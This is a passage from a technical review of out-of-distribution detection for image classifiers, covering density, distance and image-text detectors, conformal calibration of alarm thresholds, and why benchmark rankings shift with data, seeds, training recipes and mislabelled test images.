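Even an exact density model can assign high density to an image unlike its training data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, density is highest where all the numbers are zero, but almost every image drawn this way lies about √3072, or 55, units from that point. Some detectors therefore flag images with either unusually high or unusually low density. In the same experiments, this approach raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.790 but scored only 0.421 on photographs of celebrities' faces.

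Bomatter and colleagues replaced density with a method that converts an image to noise and checks whether the resulting 3,072 numbers look like independent draws from a normal distribution. One statistic compares their distribution with the normal curve, and another detects repeating patterns. The AUROC was 0.946 on house numbers and 0.671 on faces. These results are clearly better than density's, but 0.671 is still poor for telling faces from animals and vehicles. The method also wrongly flags some ordinary photographs with large plain backgrounds.

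Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and a model's rebuilt version of it. The model learns to rebuild reference images after compressing them or adding noise, and the method assumes that it can rebuild only images like those. Li and colleagues added noise to pictures of surface textures, and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often restored them accurately. This contradicts the assumption, but the evidence is weaker than the density results because the paper shows sample images rather than an error rate.

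### Distance methods beside image-text models

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place both in the same feature space. A detector built on CLIP can measure how close a photograph is to words instead of to other photographs. The simplest such method, MCM, compares the image with the names of the known categories and uses the maximum softmax probability of the similarities as its score. NegLabel adds thousands of words unrelated to those categories and flags an image when too large a share of its similarity is to the added words.

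*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with older ones and with its own, InterNeg. ImageNet is the reference data set. The first column averages the results on four data sets of plants and animals, scenes, places and textures. The other two columns give results on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark. A dash means the paper gives no result.

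| Method | What the signal compares the image with | Four data sets, AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Training images | 0.910 | – | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Category averages | – | 0.801 | 0.926 |
| Mahalanobis on CLIP features, no further training | Category averages | 0.615 | – | – |
| MCM | Category names | 0.908 | 0.601 | 0.848 |
| NegLabel | Category names and unrelated words | 0.942 | 0.752 | 0.949 |
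| InterNeg | Category names and selected words | 0.974 | 0.822 | 0.967 |

The relative Mahalanobis method takes an input's distance from each category and subtracts its distance from a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the training data. This reduces the influence of features that vary in every category.

Image-text methods lead on the easier data but not on near-OOD images, where ASH, which edits the features of an ordinary classifier and uses no text, also scores 0.822. InterNeg's FPR95 on these images is still 65%.

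The methods also weren't compared under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues took some of the other methods' results from earlier papers. InterNeg uses 16 training images per category to select its words, although they describe it as needing no training on the reference data. During the test, it also creates new text features from images it has flagged with high confidence. Another laboratory would therefore need the same training images and word list, and probably the same order of test images, to repeat the result.

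### From a distance to an alarm

A Mahalanobis signal of 16 means little until one knows what values ordinary images get. To find out, a developer can set aside n ordinary images as a calibration set, compute the signal for each, and see where a new image ranks among them. The conformal p-value expresses this rank:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 calibration images have higher scores than the new image, p is 13/1000, or 0.013. A detector that flags images when p is at most 0.05 would flag this one, but with a cutoff of 0.01 it would not.

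The cutoff is also the false alarm rate. If the new image is ordinary, it and the 999 calibration images are 1,000 draws from the same distribution, so, ignoring ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. A p-value of at most 0.05 means that it ranks in the top 50, which happens 5% of the time. This holds for any signal, whatever its distribution.

However, the calibration images must be independent of each other and of the data used to build the detector. Training images tend to lie closer to their own averages than new images do, so calibrating on them would set the alarm threshold too low. There must also be enough calibration images for the intended false alarm rate. The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself, so p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1), and a false alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration images.

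The chance that an image is ordinary depends on how common OOD images are as well as on its p-value, so a p-value of 0.013 does not mean that the image has a 1.3% chance of being ordinary.

#### One calibration set instead of many

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. In practice the developer draws only one, and its 50th-highest score becomes the alarm threshold. If that set happens to contain few unusual images, the threshold is too low, and the false alarm rate will stay above 5% for as long as the detector is in use.

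Reehorst and Schniter show how to allow for this. If a is the cutoff for p, the false alarm rate that results from a randomly drawn calibration set follows a beta distribution:

false alarm rate ~ Beta(⌊(n + 1)a⌋, n + 1 − ⌊(n + 1)a⌋)

The brackets mean rounding down. For n = 999 and a = 0.05, the distribution is Beta(50, 950), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly half of all calibration sets would give a false alarm rate above 5%.

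The remedy is a stricter cutoff. Suppose the developer wants to be 90% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. The method picks the largest cutoff at which at least 90% of the beta distribution lies below 5%. With 999 calibration images that cutoff is 0.041, so the detector flags an image only if at most 40 calibration scores are as high as the image's own. With 99 images the cutoff drops to 0.02. A developer with a small calibration set therefore has to use a lower cutoff, and the detector will miss more OOD images.

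#### Why the detection rate stays unknown

Calibration uses only in-distribution images, so it doesn't measure how many OOD images the detector will catch. If a signal has the same distribution for OOD images of dogs as for the reference data, a cutoff that flags 5% of the reference data will also flag 5% of the dogs. The detector will be useless for telling dogs from the reference data, even though its false alarm rate is the intended 5%.

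The following detection rates from Reehorst and Schniter are for a false alarm rate of 5%, with CIFAR-10 as the reference data. The last detector combines 24 scores, most of them from networks trained to match altered copies of the same image.

| Detector | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN) | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.7% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 21.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 74.9% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 32.6% |
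| Combination of 24 scores | 99.3% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 54.3% |

The thresholds were set on the test images, so the table compares the signals fairly but doesn't test the conformal guarantee. On ImageNet and LSUN, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well as flagging 5% of images at random. With house numbers as the reference data, the same formula caught 67.6% of OOD images on average. A pass criterion therefore needs both a maximum false alarm rate, which calibration can support, and a minimum detection rate on a named set of OOD images.

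### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that such failures are inherent in the signals, because neither feature distance nor uncertainty measures the probability that an image came from a different distribution.

Their first experiment estimated how well any feature-based detector could do. They took four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ordinary and OOD images. The oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the 1,000 known ones. They call the remaining error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a nearest-neighbour detector isn't limited in that way. The result is still serious, because the oracle was trained on OOD examples that a real detector would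 not have.

They then looked at features that separate the two groups but are obscured by hundreds that don't. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which features vary, and kept the number of directions that gave the best score on each OOD set. This improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD image to expect can't tell which directions to keep.

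One test of uncertainty signals used ordinary ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories. The right label for such a photograph is unclear, so its uncertainty is high, and the signals separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks made the opposite error with pictures of striped surfaces, labelling many of them confidently, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD data sets, maximum softmax probability thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images.

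### Remedies that helped only in part

Larger models helped. With maximum softmax probability, the share of ImageNet-OOD images that the detector accepted fell from 77% for ResNet-50 to 56% for the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data. Using the largest logit instead reduced it to 45%. But even with this model's features, the oracle had an error of more than 5%, and the best real detector did worse. Some of the gains from pretraining may also be illusory, because several of the best networks had trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which is where the ImageNet-OOD images come from.

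Hybrid detectors combine distance and uncertainty, and each measure is meant to detect images the other misses. They improved results on textures for many networks, but showed no consistent advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Where the network's features for OOD and ordinary images overlap, the logits overlap too, because the network computes the logits from those features.

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about sample OOD images. It improved detection on most of the new-category data sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as samples. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or unfamiliar pictures of the categories it was trained on. Using it could therefore help a developer pass a detection test but cause them to fail a performance test.

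Another option is to add an "anything else" category. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Ensembles and similar methods measure a kind of uncertainty that shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even though OOD images don't become rarer. In a small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection worse.

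Density models estimate how probable an image is under the reference distribution, which isn't enough to determine how likely it is to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on a ratio, p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which each data point is a single number. The reference data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, the OOD data follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the reference data is centred on 0, so its signal rises with distance from 0 in either direction. It therefore flags very negative numbers, although these almost certainly come from the reference distribution. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, would rank larger numbers as more suspicious and reach 0.92.

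The same ratio poses a problem for the critics, who want detectors that estimate the probability that an image is OOD. That estimate requires p(x | OOD), which a tester cannot supply without knowing what OOD images the system will receive. The critics accept that pretraining on many categories generally helps, and that an extra category can work if its examples resemble those images.

The best defence of distance signals is therefore that a signal can be useful in practice without being the right probability, as long as it separates ordinary from OOD inputs where the system will work. For example, the operators of an almond-sorting factory know roughly what else may fall onto the conveyor, so they can collect samples and measure the detection rate.

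### A graded test on a sorting machine

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide the data for such a test in *ICONIC-444*. They dropped grains, nuts, sweets, glass, stones and other small objects through a prototype sorting machine and photographed each one in free fall against a blue background. The collection has more than 3.1 million images in 444 categories. A manual check of 63,936 images found only 25 with unexpected objects, which matters because mislabelled images distort many older OOD test sets.

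They defined four classification tasks: 7 categories of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of undamaged food. Each task has four levels of OOD data. Near-OOD images show other items from the food collection. Far-OOD images come from the same machine but show non-food objects. Extreme-OOD images come from public collections such as ImageNet. Synthetic images imitate camera faults and corrupted data, with noise, stripes or blank frames. These levels are based on where the images come from, whereas OpenOOD's labels for ImageNet are based on how well existing detectors handle the images.

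The study tested 22 detectors. Its main addition is FPR99, the share of OOD objects that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to keep 99% of good objects. Keeping the usual 95% would mean throwing away one good almond in 20. The table gives FPR99 averaged over the four tasks, two types of network and three training runs.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
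| GRAM | 54.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.5% | 57.9% | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 58.3% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.7% |

GRAM measures how strongly pairs of features respond together in several layers of the network and compares the result with the training data. It performed best at every level. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance also beat maximum softmax probability at every level, which supports the practical defence.

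Krumpl and colleagues plausibly attribute this result to the controlled photographs, which produce compact, well-separated categories in feature space. The ratio of the distance between categories to the spread within them was 3.67, compared with 1.31 for ImageNet. The assumptions behind distance signals therefore hold better for the sorting machine's images. On ImageNet, methods that edit the network's features, such as ASH, did better than distance signals.

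The four levels also don't form a single scale of difficulty. The energy signal had an AUROC of 0.776 on other foods, such as peanuts, and 0.847 on non-food objects, but 0.693 on extreme images, such as holiday photographs. A developer who tests the signal only on near-OOD images therefore can't assume that it will do better on stranger ones.

ICONIC-444 sets no acceptance limit, so a buyer would have to choose one. If the buyer allowed the machine to discard 1% of good items and accept 5% of foreign ones, GRAM's average results would pass at the extreme and synthetic levels and fail at the other two. Its average over all four levels, 23.5%, would hide that difference. Averaging over foreign objects also hides differences between them. On the almond task with ResNet-18, even at the more lenient 95% setting, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes, 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

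The 99% setting also needs many ordinary images. The almond task has about 2,700 test images, so the threshold depends on the 27 or so with the highest signals. By Reehorst and Schniter's method, a factory would need at least 230 calibration images to be 90% sure of discarding at most 1% of good almonds. With exactly 230, it could flag only objects with higher signals than all 230. To repeat the test, another laboratory would also need to know which network layer supplied the features, how many neighbours the detector used, and which images its developers used for tuning. Krumpl and colleagues tried values from 50 to 1,000 for the number of neighbours and set aside six non-food categories for tuning.

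### Where image-text models fail

CLIP did much worse on the almond task than on ImageNet. With standard descriptions of the seven categories, it labelled 20.3% of the images correctly. Rewording the descriptions raised this to 34.7%. GalLoP, a method that adapts CLIP with 16 training images, reached 78.5%, compared with 95.5% for a small ResNet-18 trained on the full data.

Detection was even worse. MCM had an AUROC of 0.908 on the four data sets used with ImageNet, but here it scored 0.437 on near-OOD images, 0.375 on far-OOD, 0.229 on extreme and 0.096 on synthetic ones. All four scores are below chance, and they fall as the images become less like almonds. When an almond image was compared with a synthetic one, the signal was higher for the almond about nine times out of ten. GalLoP did better, with AUROCs between 0.688 and 0.873, but at the 95% setting it still accepted about 90% of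 other foods and non-food objects.

This is probably because CLIP was trained on images from the internet, where close-ups of falling almond fragments on a blue background are rare. The names of the seven categories therefore match real almonds poorly, and a picture of something else can match one of the names better.

Krumpl and colleagues conclude that CLIP and similar models cannot be a universal solution for OOD detection, but their evidence is narrower, covering one version of a model from 2021, three detectors and one task. Newer image-text models may perform better on almonds. Still, a developer with only almond images for calibration would not have seen the problem, because the detector would have accepted 95% of them, as intended. MCM also accepted more than 96% of everything else.

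## What happens when image benchmarks are run again

Choosing MCM for its ImageNet ranking would have produced a useless almond sorter. Rankings can also change on the same data when only a detail of the experiment differs. Since 2021, several groups have measured how much they change by repeating OOD experiments or inspecting their test images.

### Rankings that depend on the data

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained ResNet-34 networks on three collections of small images. They paired these with seven OOD collections and dropped the pairs that shared classes, which left 16. They compared maximum softmax probability (MSP), Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, a version of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters each image first. No detector beat another on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when the researchers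 cut the training data to a tenth. They attribute this drop to the many images needed to estimate a covariance matrix.

Their two artificial data sets show why testing on more pairs would not identify one signal that is always best. In one, the OOD points lie far from the ordinary points and far from the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier is very confident about them. A distance signal has an AUROC of 1 there, and MSP has 0. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and next to a few stray ordinary points. MSP has an AUROC of 1 on these, and the distance signal has 0.325.

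Zhang and colleagues later found the same inconsistency in OpenOOD. Among detectors that work on an already trained network, nearest-neighbour distance did best on near-OOD images when CIFAR-10 was the reference data, with an AUROC of 0.906, while ASH scored 0.753. When ImageNet was the reference data, ASH did best with 0.782, and nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.711.

### Random seeds and class splits

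Many researchers create OOD data by training the network on some classes of a labelled dataset and using images from the other classes as OOD. There are 210 ways to choose six training classes from ten, and about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 from ImageNet's 1,000. Researchers usually average results over three to five of these splits.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether five results per method are enough for a comparison. They ran five methods 1,000 times each on four collections of colour images, with a new random split and seed each time. The seed is the number that fixes all the random choices in an experiment, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the training images. They then imitated a typical published comparison 10,000 times, each time drawing five results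 per method and declaring the method with the highest average the winner.

On most collections, ODIN won more often than any other method, but temperature scaling and OpenMax, which adds an "other" category to the classifier, also had a substantial chance of winning on every collection. A statistical test needed more than five runs to separate nearly every pair of methods, and for several pairs even 1,000 runs weren't enough. A difference that 1,000 runs can't detect is probably too small to matter to a buyer. It is more worrying when one method wins over five runs but a different one would win over another five.

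Kirchheim and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of five fixed splits of a handwritten-digit dataset. MSP's AUROC differed between splits, but it also varied considerably among networks trained on the same split with different seeds.

A year later, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, reported a much larger effect. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed, and used photographs of house numbers as OOD images. The networks were almost equally accurate, at about 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance differed by 50 points between the best and worst network, so the method could rank first or last among the seven tested, depending on the seed.

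Their explanation is that training determines where the boundaries between classes lie but only loosely constrains the rest of the feature space. Logits depend mostly on the boundaries. A distance signal requires an estimate of the full distribution of features for each class, and here that estimate came from 5,000 images per class in about 2,000 dimensions.

OpenOOD's results suggest that a gap of 50 points is unusual. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, three times on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over four far-OOD data sets, including the house numbers. The table gives the mean AUROC and the standard deviation across the three runs.

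| Signal | Szyc and colleagues, 10 runs | OpenOOD, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.768 ± 0.149 | 0.930 ± 0.001 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.783 ± 0.063 | 0.897 ± 0.014 |
| MSP | 0.858 ± 0.011 | 0.907 ± 0.004 |
| Energy | 0.843 ± 0.015 | 0.912 ± 0.009 |

Averaging over four data sets hides some of the variation. ResNet-18 also has only 512 features, which makes its feature clouds easier to describe. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights vary even less. The credal wrapper's results on ImageNet, for example, had a spread of only 0.001. The seed therefore seems to matter most for distance signals on networks trained from scratch.

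Three runs can still miss a rare bad result. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 186 experiments on image classifiers and time-series forecasters, each run with 100 seeds. The results often weren't normally distributed, and an image classifier's average performance gave no indication of how much its performance varied between seeds. The experiments didn't test OOD detectors, but the sampling problem is the same. If one training run in 20 produces a poor detector, three runs will include no poor detector 86% of the time.

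A developer needs to know how much results vary between training seeds, because each retraining draws a new seed, but a buyer who tests the exact network in the product does not. If the acceptance limit were an AUROC of 0.85, MSP would pass on its average of 0.858 in the experiment by Szyc and colleagues. But the AUROCs of its ten networks differed by up to 0.033, so at least one network would probably have failed.

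### Training recipes

Detection results also vary between networks that share a name. Szyc and colleagues compared three public adaptations of ResNet for small images, with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. On house numbers, the AUROC of the largest-logit signal ranged from 0.701 to 0.890. Data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, had an even larger effect. The energy signal scored 0.935 on a network trained with random cropping and padding, and 0.291 on one trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training images. The MixUp network was also less accurate, at 89.4% instead of 94.0%, but that difference alone would hardly explain a score so far below chance.

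In January 2026, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, who also made ICONIC-444, extended this comparison to ImageNet in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They used eight OOD data sets in four groups: near, far, extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and synthetic.

The group of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of recipe and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector did alone, which means that some detectors work better with certain recipes. Near-OOD images hide part of this effect because they are hard for every detector. Without them, the combination's share rose to 33%.

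SCALE, which rescales a network's features before computing energy, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. It did especially well with the standard training recipe but was much less consistent with others. Researchers usually develop such detectors on the standard ResNet-50, so they may have fitted them to that network. GRAM had a slightly worse average rank of 6.54 but was steadier, losing only 1.7 points of AUROC on average when the recipe changed. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or else testing the exact combination of network and detector separately.

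GRAM's good result seems to conflict with OpenOOD, where its near-OOD AUROC with ResNet-50 was 0.617, far below MSP's 0.760. The test data are probably part of the reason. Two of the four groups here consist of digits, clothing and synthetic images, and GRAM was also very good at detecting strange images on the sorting machine. The two implementations may also differ.

The study also revises two earlier findings. The first is that more accurate classifiers are better at detection. This held only up to the standard network's accuracy of about 76%. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a decline, but a correlation so close to zero mainly shows that accuracy no longer predicts detection performance. The second finding, from OpenOOD, is that several augmentation methods improve detection.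 One of them, AugMix, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822. The new study covers a wider range of training recipes, and some of them make detection worse, including MixUp and the newer default recipe of the TorchVision software library.

The other revision concerns ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had found that MSP was typically no better than chance at telling these from OOD images. In this test, MSP scored 0.677 on them, compared with 0.907 on correctly labelled photographs, while GRAM scored 0.897 on both. The digits and synthetic images make this test easier, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. In both studies, however, the classifier's mistakes most affected signals based only on its output.

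### Detector settings and the number of data sets

Most detectors have hyperparameters, settings such as the number of neighbours that the developer chooses rather than learns from data. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much these settings affect seven classical anomaly detectors on 690 data sets of tables rather than images. They varied one choice at a time, 100 times each, and calculated the standard deviation of each detector's rank.

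The ranks typically moved by about 0.34 places, which matters because the average ranks of all seven detectors spanned only 1.51 places, from 3.37 to 4.88. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the set-ups. A researcher would need to try at most eight random set-ups to find one in which a reasonably good detector wins. Trying more set-ups would help a weak detector little, since one came first only once in 1,016 set-ups and another never did.

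Hyperparameters and the selection of data sets caused most of the variation in results. The choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve mattered less, and the random seed hardly mattered. The seed result doesn't contradict Szyc and colleagues, because these detectors have no neural network to retrain and each set-up's results were averaged over 100 data sets.

Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 data sets, enough to reduce the movement in rank to about 0.2 places. OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark has one reference data set and five OOD sets. Nobody is likely to assemble 200 image data sets with carefully checked labels, so image rankings will probably remain valid only for conditions close to the ones tested.

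### A new task or a new image-text model

Zero-shot detectors need only the names of the known classes and an image-text model such as CLIP, so it is easy to reuse the winner of an ImageNet benchmark on other tasks. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven such detectors with 17 reference data sets and three image-text models. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one reference data set. Changing only the image-text model changed which detector did best in 7 of 13 comparisons, and most of these wins were too clear to be chance.

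An image's similarities to the class names have a general level, meaning how high they are overall, and may also have sharpness, meaning that one stands out from the rest. The softmax step in MCM cancels the level and leaves only sharpness, while the largest raw similarity measures mainly level. For a collection of bird photographs, level separated the birds from other images almost perfectly, so the largest similarity had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for MCM. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 class names, sharpness worked better.

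CLIP failed on almonds, and NegLabel's added words were also unreliable. They lowered MCM's FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits, because the dictionary they come from contains few words that help distinguish digits from other images.

As a remedy, De la Jara and colleagues propose comparing level, sharpness and the original signal with their usual values on reference images, then relying on the most suspicious of the three. This lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The method reduces the harm from choosing a bad detector, but an error rate of nearly a third is still far too high for most uses.

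### Test labels used for tuning

Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at different points in training. If they choose the checkpoint with the best test result, that result will be partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten results will be about 0.83 on average.

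Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, examined the code of a benchmark for detecting unusual graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds. They found that the code kept the checkpoint with the highest test AUROC. The benchmark's paper did not mention this, though it did disclose that its makers had tuned hyperparameters on the test data. Lu and Yan found one or both practices in 8 of 14 other code bases.

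Lu and Yan retrained the benchmark's 12 detectors and compared the checkpoint chosen with test labels to the final one from the same training run. Choosing with test labels raised the average AUROC by 5.1 points. When they chose the checkpoint on one half of the test graphs and measured it on the other half, about half of this gain disappeared. The rest of the gain is real, but a developer without labelled anomalies could not have obtained it. The same two detectors ranked highest under every rule for choosing the checkpoint, but the order below them changed.

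The evidence from images is milder. Tajwar and colleagues found that ODIN and Mahalanobis distance improved when tuned on OOD images, but their ranking still depended on the amount of training data. In Lee and Kang's tests on ImageNet, fitting a linear rule inflated the result, but tuning one constant did not. The more choices are based on the test labels, the more likely the result is to overstate performance.

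### Which causes matter most

The studies used different data and measures, so the causes can't be ranked exactly. In most of them, the choice of reference and OOD data has the largest effect, including in the 2021 study of 16 pairs and the 2026 study of 17 reference data sets. The match between detector and training recipe comes next, along with the detector's own settings. Test labels can add about five points, which is more than the margin between many competing methods.

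It is harder to say how much random seeds and class splits matter. Studies from 2022 and 2023 suggested they were the main problem, but the 2026 work partly revises this. Their effect can be very large for a distance signal on a newly trained network and negligible for a detector that averages over many data sets. Which images a tester draws from a given OOD collection matters little. When Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 10,000 images, AUROC changed by about one point.

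### Test sets that contain the known classes

All these comparisons assume that the test images have the right labels. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In three sets, more than half of the images contained one.

Some of these errors affect whole categories. For example, the Places data set has a "hayfield" category, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others occur in single images, such as a picture of a zebra in the texture category "striped".

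The next table compares their counts with later results from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, an accurate modern network. FPR95 here is the share of supposed OOD images that the best detector accepts when set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

| OOD test set | Images containing a known class | Best FPR95 with EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
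| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

A perfect detector would accept the images that contain known classes, but the benchmark would count each one as an error, giving the detector an FPR95 of about 57% on Places. The actual detector scored 25.3%, so it must have flagged more than half of the images with known objects. These mistakes improved its score. It presumably missed the objects because many are small or in the background.

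Better networks can therefore get worse scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer correctly recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as a false acceptance. The weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, and the test counted this as a correct rejection. Faulty images also obscure differences between detectors. When the researchers removed the faulty images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

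SSB-hard matters most today because it supplies half of OpenOOD's near-OOD score for ImageNet. The ensemble that scored 0.849 on NINCO scored 0.717 on SSB-hard. If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images contain known classes and the ensemble cannot tell these from ordinary photographs, they contribute an AUROC of 0.5. The score on the remaining images would then be (0.717 − 0.416 × 0.5) / 0.584, or about 0.87. This estimate is generous, because detectors do flag some of the faulty images. If those images contribute 0.6 instead, the score on the rest is 0.80. In both cases, much of SSB-hard's apparent difficulty may come from labeling errors.

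#### How NINCO avoids the problem

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement. While they inspected its images, their software displayed a network's top five predictions beside each one to help them remember ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed every image in which an object from one of these classes was even partly visible, and every doubtful case. They also interpreted the class names broadly. For example, ImageNet's orangutan class includes the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans too.

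#### OOD images inside ImageNet itself

The opposite error also occurs, when an image used as an ordinary example shows none of the known classes. Most of these tests use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as ordinary images. An earlier project relabelled them and left 2,597 without any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people examine each of these independently, with the help of a reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar classes. A third person joined them to settle disagreements. They found a known class in 962 images and could not decide on 980. The other 655 showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that the original labels call an electric ray.

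These 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, so they barely affect a threshold that accepts 95% of it. They are very hard when used as a separate test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best FPR95 with EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. If a buyer allowed at most 20%, the network would pass on NINCO but fail on Fi-ImageNet-1k, even though both test sets were carefully checked.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is an atypical sample of unfamiliar images, because the people who first labelled ImageNet got every image in it wrong. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, in which case the networks learned some of them as correct. Still, the networks can distinguish these images from the ImageNet classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave an image-text model the true names of the 522 unfamiliar things in the set, its FPR95 fell to 6.0%, compared with 51.3% when the names were guessed by a language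 model from the ImageNet classes. Most of the improvement came from the true names, which a real operator wouldn't have.

### Two meanings of FPR95

Suppose a detector computes the following signals for 100 ordinary and 100 OOD images.

| Signal | Ordinary images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 85 |

If ordinary images are the positive class, the detector must accept 95 of the 100 ordinary images. It does so at an alarm threshold of 0.5, but it also accepts 15 of the 100 OOD images, so FPR95 is 15%. If OOD images are the positive class, the detector must flag 95 of them. This requires lowering the threshold to 0.15, at which the detector also flags 60 ordinary images, so FPR95 is 60%. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases. If the acceptance limit for FPR95 is 20%, the detector passes under the first definition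 and fails under the second.

The main benchmarks differ in which images they count as positive. OpenOOD counts OOD images as positive, while NINCO, Fi-ImageNet-1k and ICONIC-444's FPR99 measure count ordinary images as positive. Tajwar and colleagues call ordinary images positive but fix the detection rate for OOD images at 95%, so their "FNR95" is the same quantity as OpenOOD's FPR95.

Similar FPR95 figures can therefore describe opposite errors. MSP's FPR95 on OpenOOD's near-OOD images is 65.7%, which means it wrongly flags about two thirds of in-distribution images as OOD. The best FPR95 for EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 65.0%, but there it means that about two thirds of OOD images go undetected.

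### What to fix and publish

For a comparison between two laboratories to hold, both need to fix the following items before the test and publish them with the result.

- The trained network itself, or failing that its exact code, training recipe and stopping point. Szyc and colleagues found that stopping a few epochs earlier or later could change which detector came first on house numbers, although accuracy hardly moved.
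- The number of training runs and the result of each one. Kirchheim and colleagues showed how easily an average of five runs names a winner by chance.
- The list of known and held-out classes, if the test divides one collection. The same 1,000-run experiment shows that "six of ten classes" isn't enough information.
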